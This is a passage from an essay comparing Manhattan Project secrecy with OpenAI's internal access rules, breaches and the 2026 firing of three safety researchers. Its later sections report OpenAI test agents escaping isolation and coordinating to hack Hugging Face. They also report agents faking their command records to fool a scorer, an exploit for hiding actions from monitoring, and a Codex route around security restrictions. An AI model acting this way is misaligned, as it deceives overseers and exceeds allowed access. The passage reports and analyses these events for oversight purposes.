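Szilard tried to gather scientists' views openly, at least among those with clearance, rather than privately as the poll did. His first petition, dated July 3, asked President Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It got 59 signatures at Chicago, according to notes on Szilard's text in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*. Instead of submitting it, he rewrote it to win more support.

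The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard and 69 others at Chicago signed it, only 11 more people than had signed the earlier, stronger version.

Szilard doubted that the petition would change the decision, but he wrote to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos that it was still important for a large number of scientists to go on record. He asked that every member of each group get an opportunity to sign (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*).

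Eugene Wigner, a physicist who had signed the petition at Chicago, took a copy to Oak Ridge. The author Peter Wyden reported that 88 people had signed it, and many more were ready to, when the military stopped its circulation on the grounds that it hinted the bomb was nearly ready. Gest, who examined the original sheets in the National Archives decades later, found 67 Oak Ridge signatures, including his own. These were on a differently worded statement, which asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction.

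The Army's objection had some merit, because a document showing that scientists expected an atomic bomb to be used soon would have been valuable to an enemy. But the people Wigner approached already worked on the project, and if the Army was worried only about a leak, it could have let them sign under guard.

The petition failed at Los Alamos, where scientists could talk to each other more freely. Szilard had asked the physicist Edward Teller to help with it. Teller later said that Oppenheimer talked him out of it by arguing that scientists should not apply such political pressure. He told an interviewer that he was ashamed to have given in, according to the Nuclear Museum.

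Teller's letter to Szilard at the time gives a different impression. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) said that he wasn't really convinced by Szilard's objections. He thought that using the bomb in combat might help persuade the public that another war would be fatal. He argued that scientists shouldn't get a special say in how the bomb was used just because they had happened to build it, and he wanted to lift the secrecy so that the public could decide. The historian Martin Sherwin found evidence that Teller had never really disagreed with Oppenheimer. In either case, no access rule stopped Teller from showing his colleagues the petition. He chose not to, perhaps after some persuasion from Oppenheimer, whom he worked for.

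### What happened to the signatures

Szilard wanted the petition to reach the president unopened. His colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave it to Compton on July 19, by Gest's account. Groves had it sent from Compton to Nichols, then to himself, then to Stimson. Nichols forwarded the papers on July 25 and recommended that they go to Truman "with the proper comments". Nichols thought sending them to Truman would help confine the scientists to proper channels, and he told Groves that the papers generally supported the existing plans.

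The scientists' petitions reached Secretary of War Henry Stimson's office on August 1, 1945, five days before the US bombed Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant put them in a secret file. In a May 1946 memo, Captain Gordon Arneson wrote that they were not sent on to the president because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and the president was out of the country.

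None of those reasons involved keeping a secret from an enemy. Truman was entitled to know everything in the petition, but the officials who controlled its route decided that he didn't need to see it. Secrecy made that route harder to avoid, because the scientists couldn't go to a newspaper, but Szilard would have revealed nothing improper by sending a sealed envelope to the White House.

A faster delivery probably would not have changed the decision. Gest agreed with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum. Truman had also received objections in other ways. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, who had opposed using the bomb without warning, had told him in person that an invasion would be unnecessary. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years*, a 1963 press report, mentions a letter from a man involved in atomic production that apparently reached the president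 too.

The restrictions had a clearer effect on the scientists' ability to find each other. The Army banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, and Szilard correctly guessed from the ban that a test was close. The Army also cut short the signing of the petition at Oak Ridge. Gest counted about 152 signatures across three versions of the petition, but found no evidence that Szilard ever knew how many people at Oak Ridge had supported him. If he didn't, he knew of only about half of the protest he had organized.

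Fear may have kept others from signing the petition. Szilard told his colleagues that they could speak up without risking life or liberty, though they might displease the people in charge. On the day Szilard wrote this, Groves sought evidence against him by writing to Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's science adviser, to ask what Szilard had said at a meeting between them two years earlier. Lindemann replied that Szilard had complained about excessive compartmentalization but had guarded secrets "to the point of brusqueness" (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Later lists in the Army's files marked the petition's signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and recorded when many of them left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the documents, concluded that officials probably used the lists for retaliation, but the lists alone don't prove it.

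After the bombings, Szilard tried to make the petition public, but Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer explained in a letter that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project that might have slowed the work. The bomb was public knowledge by then, so the classification protected the Army from embarrassment. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

### Fuchs and the price of openness

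Groves had good reason to fear open discussion at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British team, worked in the laboratory's theoretical division and passed secrets to the Soviet Union, including the implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. Fuchs was Feynman's friend in the dormitory and lent him his car so that Feynman could visit his dying wife. Feynman later learned that Fuchs had used the same car to carry secrets to Santa Fe. Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog lists the Fuchs case and the first Soviet atomic bomb test, in 1949, among the shocks of late 1949 and early 1950.

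Fuchs's spying is strong evidence that having clearance and working behind the fence didn't make someone trustworthy. Groves's stricter rule might not have stopped him, because he worked on implosion and his own job required much of the information he stole. Compartmentalization could have kept him from learning about other parts of the bomb in meetings and casual conversation, which might have made his reports less useful.

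Other protections at Los Alamos were also weak, so a spy didn't have to rely on colloquia to learn secrets. The laboratory at first kept its secret papers in wooden cabinets with ordinary padlocks, and Feynman showed that he could pull documents out from underneath without opening the lock. He once emptied Teller's locked desk drawer during a meeting. After the war he opened a set of nine filing cabinets containing a copy of every document in the laboratory's library. Their owner had set all the combinations to the first digits of the well-known mathematical constant *e*.

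In a letter of November 1946, which Wellerstein reproduces, Groves told the incoming head of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission that he had cleared certain people despite considerable doubt about their character, associations and "absolute loyalty", because he judged it to be in the national interest. The project needed rare skills quickly, so Groves couldn't employ only people he was sure of. That was an argument for telling each of them less.

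The benefit of the openness is just as hard to measure. Los Alamos designed and built its weapons in less than three years, and Oppenheimer believed that free discussion was essential to this. But there was no second Los Alamos under Groves's strict rule to compare it with. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, noted that histories of the project have emphasized the scientists' brilliance at Los Alamos, while Groves saw their work as crucial but only one of many parts of the project. Most of the other parts ran under his rule and also delivered in time.

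## OpenAI's internal access rules and the breaches they answer

An engineer who left OpenAI in mid-2025 wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* that the company had started like Los Alamos, as a group of scientists and tinkerers at the forefront of their field. By the time he left, it had grown from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in about a year, and he found it "a very secretive place".

It is harder to establish how much OpenAI's own staff could see. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had put up strict barriers between projects. Reuters reported in November 2026 that anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects, including ones unrelated to their work.

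### The tent around o1

One of the projects OpenAI restricted access to was o1, its first model trained to reason at length in a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI developed it in 2024 under the codename "Strawberry". Under information tenting, employees needed specific clearance for the project and could discuss it only with others who were cleared, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* adds that the rule covered conversations in shared areas of the office. Employees on the project therefore had to find out whether a colleague was also on it before discussing it there.

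OpenAI's tents separated teams' code and data as well as their conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing". Such a rule harms both secrecy and work, because someone who needs one detail of a project either goes without it or learns the rest too. The same person said OpenAI had since loosened the rule and was giving more people access to just the parts they needed.

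These claims come from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper, and the three articles appear to repeat its report rather than confirm it. If the report is right, the tent covered chain-of-thought training, which Buck and Anders named as one of the few algorithmic secrets that matter for judging whether a model is safe. A safety researcher outside the tent couldn't have asked how OpenAI trained the reasoning, nor could a worried colleague inside have asked for her opinion. People inside could still compare their worries with each other. None of the articles describes a danger that staff missed because of the tent.

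OpenAI's other measures withheld much less of the information employees need to judge a danger. The company kept some systems offline, put fingerprint locks on sensitive labs, and blocked internal systems from connecting to the internet unless someone had approved the connection. These measures make it harder to copy model weights out of the company, but engineers can still discuss test results with each other.

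SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI sped up the effort after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. DeepSeek had allegedly trained it on the answers of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to one incident. That is plausible for tenting, since the tent around o1 was older than DeepSeek's model. Tenting also wouldn't prevent distillation, because a competitor can collect a model's answers by using the product like any other customer.

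### One repository for most of the code

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) relies mainly on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said the company stored most of its code in a single shared repository, or "monorepo". It had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and GitHub, a code-hosting service.

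OpenAI disputed how much this exposed. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo does not contain all of its code or the critical details of its models, such as the weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company has restricted access to sensitive work.

The former engineer's account supports both sides. He describes a "giant monorepo" and says OpenAI relied so heavily on Slack that he received about ten emails in his whole time there. But he also mentions a handful of separate Slack workspaces with different permissions, so the company did restrict some access.

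OpenAI staff could read colleagues' work but didn't always keep up with it. The engineer recalls that three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, existed before the company decided to launch it. He also saw about half a dozen pieces of shared code for the same routine jobs. He presents this duplication partly as a strength, since small groups could start work without asking permission. It also suggests that a warning sign in one team's files could go unread by everyone else, even without a rule restricting access.

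### How both reports can be true

The two reports partly describe different material. OpenAI could keep o1 in a tent while most of its other code sat in the shared repository. The reports also cover different periods. The Financial Times described rules from 2024 and the first half of 2025, while Reuters' sources described a period that began before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and said some of the loose practices had ended.

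A rule about conversation also depends on staff obeying it, while a lock on a file works whether they want to obey or not. A company can easily be strict about conversation and lax about files. Suppose an engineer isn't cleared to discuss a project but can open the repository that holds its code. An honest engineer would follow the rule and have no reason to look at the code, but a spy could read it without asking anyone.

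That combination mainly restrains people who follow the rules. It would also tend to cause more comparison loss than evidence loss, because staff could look up many of the facts but couldn't discuss them. How far this applied to OpenAI depends on how much tented work was in the shared repository, and the company's reply implies that much of it wasn't there.

### What intruders and insiders took

In 2023 an outsider got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their models, and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI told Reuters that the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. According to SweClockers' *Open AI hackat*, which relays a New York Times report, the forum was separate from other internal systems and the intruder got no login details for them.

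OpenAI's leaders told the staff and the board about the breach in April 2023, according to Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024). They didn't tell the public, because the intruder had not touched customers' or partners' data. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they saw no connection to a foreign government and no risk to national security. But several employees feared that China or another state might be trying to steal the company's technology.

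The intruder could read what every employee could read. Company-wide channels carry this risk because a break-in through any one account exposes all of them. But they also let an employee post a worry and know that everyone else can see it, which is about as close to common knowledge as a large company gets. If OpenAI had closed them after the intrusion, it would have protected some technical details, but employees would have lost this way of sharing their worries.

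That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He was concerned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and after the intrusion he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. SweClockers reports that he was dismissed for leaking internal secrets. Aschenbrenner says it was because of his warnings about security, but a company spokesperson denied this. He later published proposals for much greater secrecy in AI development.

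The case at Google, an OpenAI competitor, is the only one here that has ended in a conviction. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found a former Google engineer guilty of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. When he was arrested in March 2024, the US Department of Justice alleged that he had taken more than 500 files while covertly working for companies based in China. Like Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, he was a trusted insider, so a need-to-know rule could at best have limited him to the information his job required.

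In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI and then told the company how. According to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI*, on July 23 they found a bug in Discourse, an outside service that hosts OpenAI's discussion forum. They asked Claude, an AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to write code that exploited it. The first version of Claude they tried failed, but Anthropic released a newer one that evening, and by the next day it had found a way in.

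The researchers collected login tokens, strings of characters that let a user into an online service, from the forum's server. Some belonged to OpenAI employees, and those tokens also gave access to ChatGPT and the company's GitHub account. The researchers could then read files in the monorepo by asking ChatGPT for them. They stopped once they realized that the data was sensitive, but first they proposed a harmless edit to one file to prove they had been there.

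OpenAI said its review found only "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories. People familiar with the company's systems told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by Mint, that the monorepo holds many algorithmic secrets but probably not the model weights. Their account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that the repository lacks its models' critical details, unless the company meant "critical" narrowly.

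Of all these incidents, this one gives the best reason to restrict access to code. Someone who steals an employee's token can open whatever that employee can. If each employee had been able to open only the code for their own projects, the stolen tokens would have exposed much less. OpenAI could make that change without any new rule about what its employees may say to each other.

### The recorder in the conference room

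On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

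Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. The court has set his trial for January 20, but his lawyers plan to ask for a delay. Early statements by officials suggested a foreign plot. In October, prosecutors argued that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. The prosecutors cited his frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI venture.

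By late November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. *'No spy story'* in Hindustan Times reported that the judge released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at that point. But at the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of which were of meetings at OpenAI, and trade-secret material on his computer. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

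Tenting would do little against a recorder in that room. It limits a project's secrets to the people admitted to it, but senior executives need to know about many projects and were discussing them aloud. If anything, tenting gives a spy more to gain by listening to those executives, because fewer people know the whole picture.

### Searching with AI

Reuters reported that the monorepo was so dense and complicated that this may have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. As a result, even under the same access rule, people can find far more of what they were already allowed to open. Suppose a secret becomes clear only to someone who finds three particular documents among 20,000. A person who skims one document a minute for eight hours a day needs about 42 working days to get through them all, while an AI search tool might find the three in minutes.

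Prosecutors allege in a court filing that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, the criminal complaint also describes searches with a "productivity tool" for office buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and the places where executives met. A room's location and an executive's calendar are routine office information, but together they can show someone where and when to place a recorder. Groves had feared that an enemy would combine minor facts in this way.

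An engineer worried by one odd test result could use the same tool to ask whether other teams had recorded anything similar about the same model. If they had, she could ask whether the results all came from one faulty testing tool, which would make them a single piece of evidence. In the earlier example of four teams that each put the danger at 14%, a search like this could have brought their findings together without a meeting.

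The tool would help less with comparison loss. It can find a colleague's written objection, but not a worry the colleague has kept to herself or anything else that nobody wrote down. Conjecture, for one, kept its secrets out of writing by default. If the tool respects access lists, as it should, it won't show her anything from a tent she hasn't been admitted to. At an AI company, the tool may also run on a model closely related to the one she is worried about, so she would want to read the documents herself.

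Her searches would probably leave a record, too. The filings against Alfozan quote or describe what he allegedly typed, so somebody was able to recover it. An employee who looks up an unreleased model's worst test results, its launch date and the names of people who objected to it may have good reasons, but a security team could easily mistake her for someone preparing a leak. If she expects that, she might not search at all.

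### Employees who wanted tighter access

Not all OpenAI staff wanted more openness. Even before ChatGPT's launch, some repeatedly told senior leaders and the board that the company's controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. According to Reuters, some of them came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders had therefore heard these concerns before the company tightened its controls.

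Security and safety concerns often overlap. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so people who fear dangerous AI have good reason to want the weights secured. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, closed-off computing environments where researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always tested. A weak sandbox could let an attacker in or a model out. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI said that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

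Tighter security conflicts with speed. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts employees and may lead to breakthroughs. Those reasons are commercial, and if a company gives up openness for other commercial reasons, it may never consider that its staff also used that openness to judge danger.

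In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Greg Brockman, its president, said they had found and fixed "a number of serious issues". In early November, OpenAI announced another internal security sprint and raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws, to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings. It also said researchers from Cathedral Systems, a security startup, would test its defenses, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Days earlier, Cathedral had said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the exposed data included business contacts and basic account records.

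None of the measures in the November announcement limits what OpenAI's employees may tell each other. The company's security briefings also mostly concern outsiders. They warn staff about strangers who befriend them at a playground and then ask about work, and about people listening in cafés, according to NDTV Profit's *Sex, Bribes And Spies*. They also tell employees to wipe the whiteboard after a meeting. An employee can follow this advice and still tell a colleague that a test result worries her, unless the result belongs to a project the colleague isn't on.

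## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on the safety of its models. OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers.

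The three researchers had warned colleagues about new model designs that could make a model's reasoning harder to read. A company can usually describe a worrying test result without revealing how it built the model, but discussing a worrying design without revealing part of it is much harder. Designs are also among the secrets that competitors most want.

### Reading a model's reasoning

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another AI model checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a task.

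Investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were trying to fool the program that scored them. Some learned to fake the record of the commands they ran, and the investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. But the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning. That reasoning indicated that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which the commands alone might not have revealed.

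This kind of monitoring has limits even when the reasoning is readable. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had AI agents analyze them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and they made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time.

Monitoring also depends on the model doing its important thinking in writing. Balesni worried that companies would make models "much better at thinking inside their heads", according to a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, he and Korbak led a paper urging companies to keep models' chains of thought readable. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

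Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that one of Korbak's jobs at OpenAI was to find out why the reasoning of "Astra-class models" had become harder to monitor. Astra was OpenAI's newest model at the time.

### The route of the proposal

In the summer of 2026, some employees of AI companies discussed efforts to build models that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

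By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. They argued that companies should agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni says he showed it to colleagues and discussed it with a senior executive and a board member. He also says that OpenAI authorized him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

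Within that Slack channel, need-to-know rules don't seem to have done much to stop people from seeing evidence or comparing their concerns. Two dozen people could open the same document, and each knew that the others could too. Anyone there who shared Balesni's worry could have said so in front of the chief scientist.

But OpenAI's staff couldn't reach an agreement between companies by talking only to each other. A company that gives up a more powerful design falls behind competitors that use it, and Pachocki himself publicly raised concerns about a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If every company had kept the subject internal, there could have been comparison loss between companies, with researchers at each wanting an agreement without knowing that their counterparts wanted one too.

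An outside researcher like Greenblatt could help with this, as long as he didn't learn too much. The basic argument for readable reasoning doesn't require describing any particular design. But it is hard to remove every secret from such a proposal, because if OpenAI employees urge the industry not to build something, a reader may guess that OpenAI has considered building it. The three researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). If he alone decided which details were sensitive, OpenAI was relying on his judgment.

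### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI had already let outsiders read its models' reasoning. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw chain of thought. METR was under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication.

The Hugging Face inquiry caused more friction. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak said he had raised the opposite concern internally, that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to work with METR, and he became its main technical contact.

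On July 29, OpenAI agreed with METR and Redwood on seven questions. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behavior. The agreement left out how the behavior had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes worked.

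Two METR employees and Greenblatt were supposed to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to address gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They started with about 285 transcripts, and on the third visit OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196. Wijk and colleagues said that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise the report.

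The investigators couldn't question the main model behind the attack, a research model that OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request more data, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's instructions. The investigators could easily have missed this lead if they had only read transcripts, but they couldn't pursue it because it was out of scope.

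OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from the report, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. Wijk and colleagues said that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. In one marked redaction, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model, to protect its intellectual property. Readers therefore learned a lot about what the agents did and thought, but less about how OpenAI had made them.

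METR and Redwood also tested a broader arrangement at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, called an embedded evaluation, in which outside safety researchers work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Each group sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and kept the devices it issued them on the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

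The two researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around security restrictions and act with its user's full permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary on October 22, after OpenAI had removed some of the findings METR could share. METR and Redwood could independently disclose such redactions in some earlier evaluations but not in this one, so outsiders have no good way to judge how much the missing material matters. The two groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

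Even when evaluators can disclose redactions, they may not object to all of them. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier review that covered OpenAI, METR acknowledged that it had a relatively high bar for contesting redactions because it relies on good working relationships with companies. Companies had removed some interesting supporting details, and METR did not mark those removals in the report.

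OpenAI's caution has some basis. AI companies fear that evaluators could take secrets to competitors, and evaluators can also be hacked. In the security incidents that METR disclosed in August, attackers could in principle have accessed some sensitive model outputs, though METR believes they didn't.

### The leak investigation and the firings

On September 1, the technology news site The Information reported that a new technique made Astra more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

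OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including Balesni, Korbak and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators saw that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

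Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies giving The Information any confidential information. The three researchers also deny being its source. OpenAI's public statements accuse them of mishandling sensitive information but not of leaking to the press.

By the researchers' accounts, OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. It gave no details of what he had said or when. He told the Journal that OpenAI had described this as a breach of trust through "unsanctioned channels". Korbak had communicated with Greenblatt on Signal as well as OpenAI's Slack while Greenblatt was under contract to METR for the inquiry. He replied that talking to METR was his job and that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. He believes OpenAI really fired him for months of warnings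 about losing the ability to monitor AI agents, according to The Indian Express (2026).

Balesni said OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He and Korbak both said that OpenAI's leaders cited their disappearing messages. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns, but predicted that it wouldn't because, he said, the firings were "pretextual" (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

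OpenAI told Wang that it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. Wang said she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She said that in September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and didn't share its contents. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it's hard to tell what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

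OpenAI's first public statement, on October 1, said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The company later said that they had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A spokeswoman said that using Signal wasn't approved, but that it wasn't the only reason for the firings. In a public note on October 9, OpenAI's research leaders referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in their letter. The leaders said the company was extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes.

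If OpenAI is right, the researchers have left out the most serious part of what they did. The company said it generally keeps employment matters private, and it might also be unable to explain which secret someone mishandled without revealing it. But nobody outside the company can check an accusation this vague, and the three say they never received a written explanation either. The disappearing messages make the accusation even harder to check, because they might have supported OpenAI's case or cleared the researchers.

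Holding the researchers' views can't have been enough to get someone fired. In July, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development that used Wang's term, "pacing". OpenAI could still have objected to how persistently the three pushed their views, or to their contact with people who might publicize their concerns. The evidence neither shows nor rules out retaliation.

### Fear among colleagues

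On October 8, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that statements about their firing, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak later told the Journal that colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that staff were hearing vague rumors meant to discredit the three.

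These claims are weak evidence. They are secondhand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, and the researchers didn't name the frightened colleagues or say how many there were. But frightened employees would be unlikely to let anyone quote them by name, so the lack of named accounts in news reports doesn't show that staff felt safe.

The day before the three researchers' open letter appeared on social media, an OpenAI research leader wrote in a memo to employees, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which were to keep the commitment to outside evaluators, keep models' reasoning readable, and preserve open discussion with researchers elsewhere, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI added in a later public note that staff debated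 safety every day, often in highly critical terms.

This should reassure an employee who wants to object to a test result in a meeting, but it is less helpful to one who wants to message an evaluator about it. The note calls the company's policies clear but doesn't identify the rule the three broke or what they should have done instead. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues complained that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

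A firing can silence a whole group by frightening one person. In the earlier example of ten worried employees with speaking thresholds from 0 to 9, all ten spoke because one person was willing to go first. If a firing raised that person's threshold from 0 to 1, nobody would speak, even though the other nine were as willing as before. This would happen whether or not the firing was justified, provided the first person thought it might have been for speaking up. Real groups are less fragile than this, but the example suggests that OpenAI should care what its staff believe about the firings, even if it had good grounds for them.

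OpenAI also had problems when employees did speak up. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a congressional letter about two employees who, according to the letter, warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move quickly so that models could ship on time.

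### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, signed that letter, dated October 29. They asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offense. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Sam Altman, its chief executive, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer.

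The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The term is awkward because a whistleblower usually reveals something an employer wants to hide, and the three insist that they revealed nothing confidential. A promise to protect only whistleblowers might not cover an employee who talked to METR as part of her job.

In November, California sued OpenAI. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and he accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The remarks ITPro quotes are about the behavior of OpenAI's models and the company's internal culture, and do not mention the dismissals.

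The three researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in mid-November the company announced agreements for embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of Altman's pledge in September to let evaluators in on the same terms as employees.

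### What a written rule could have settled

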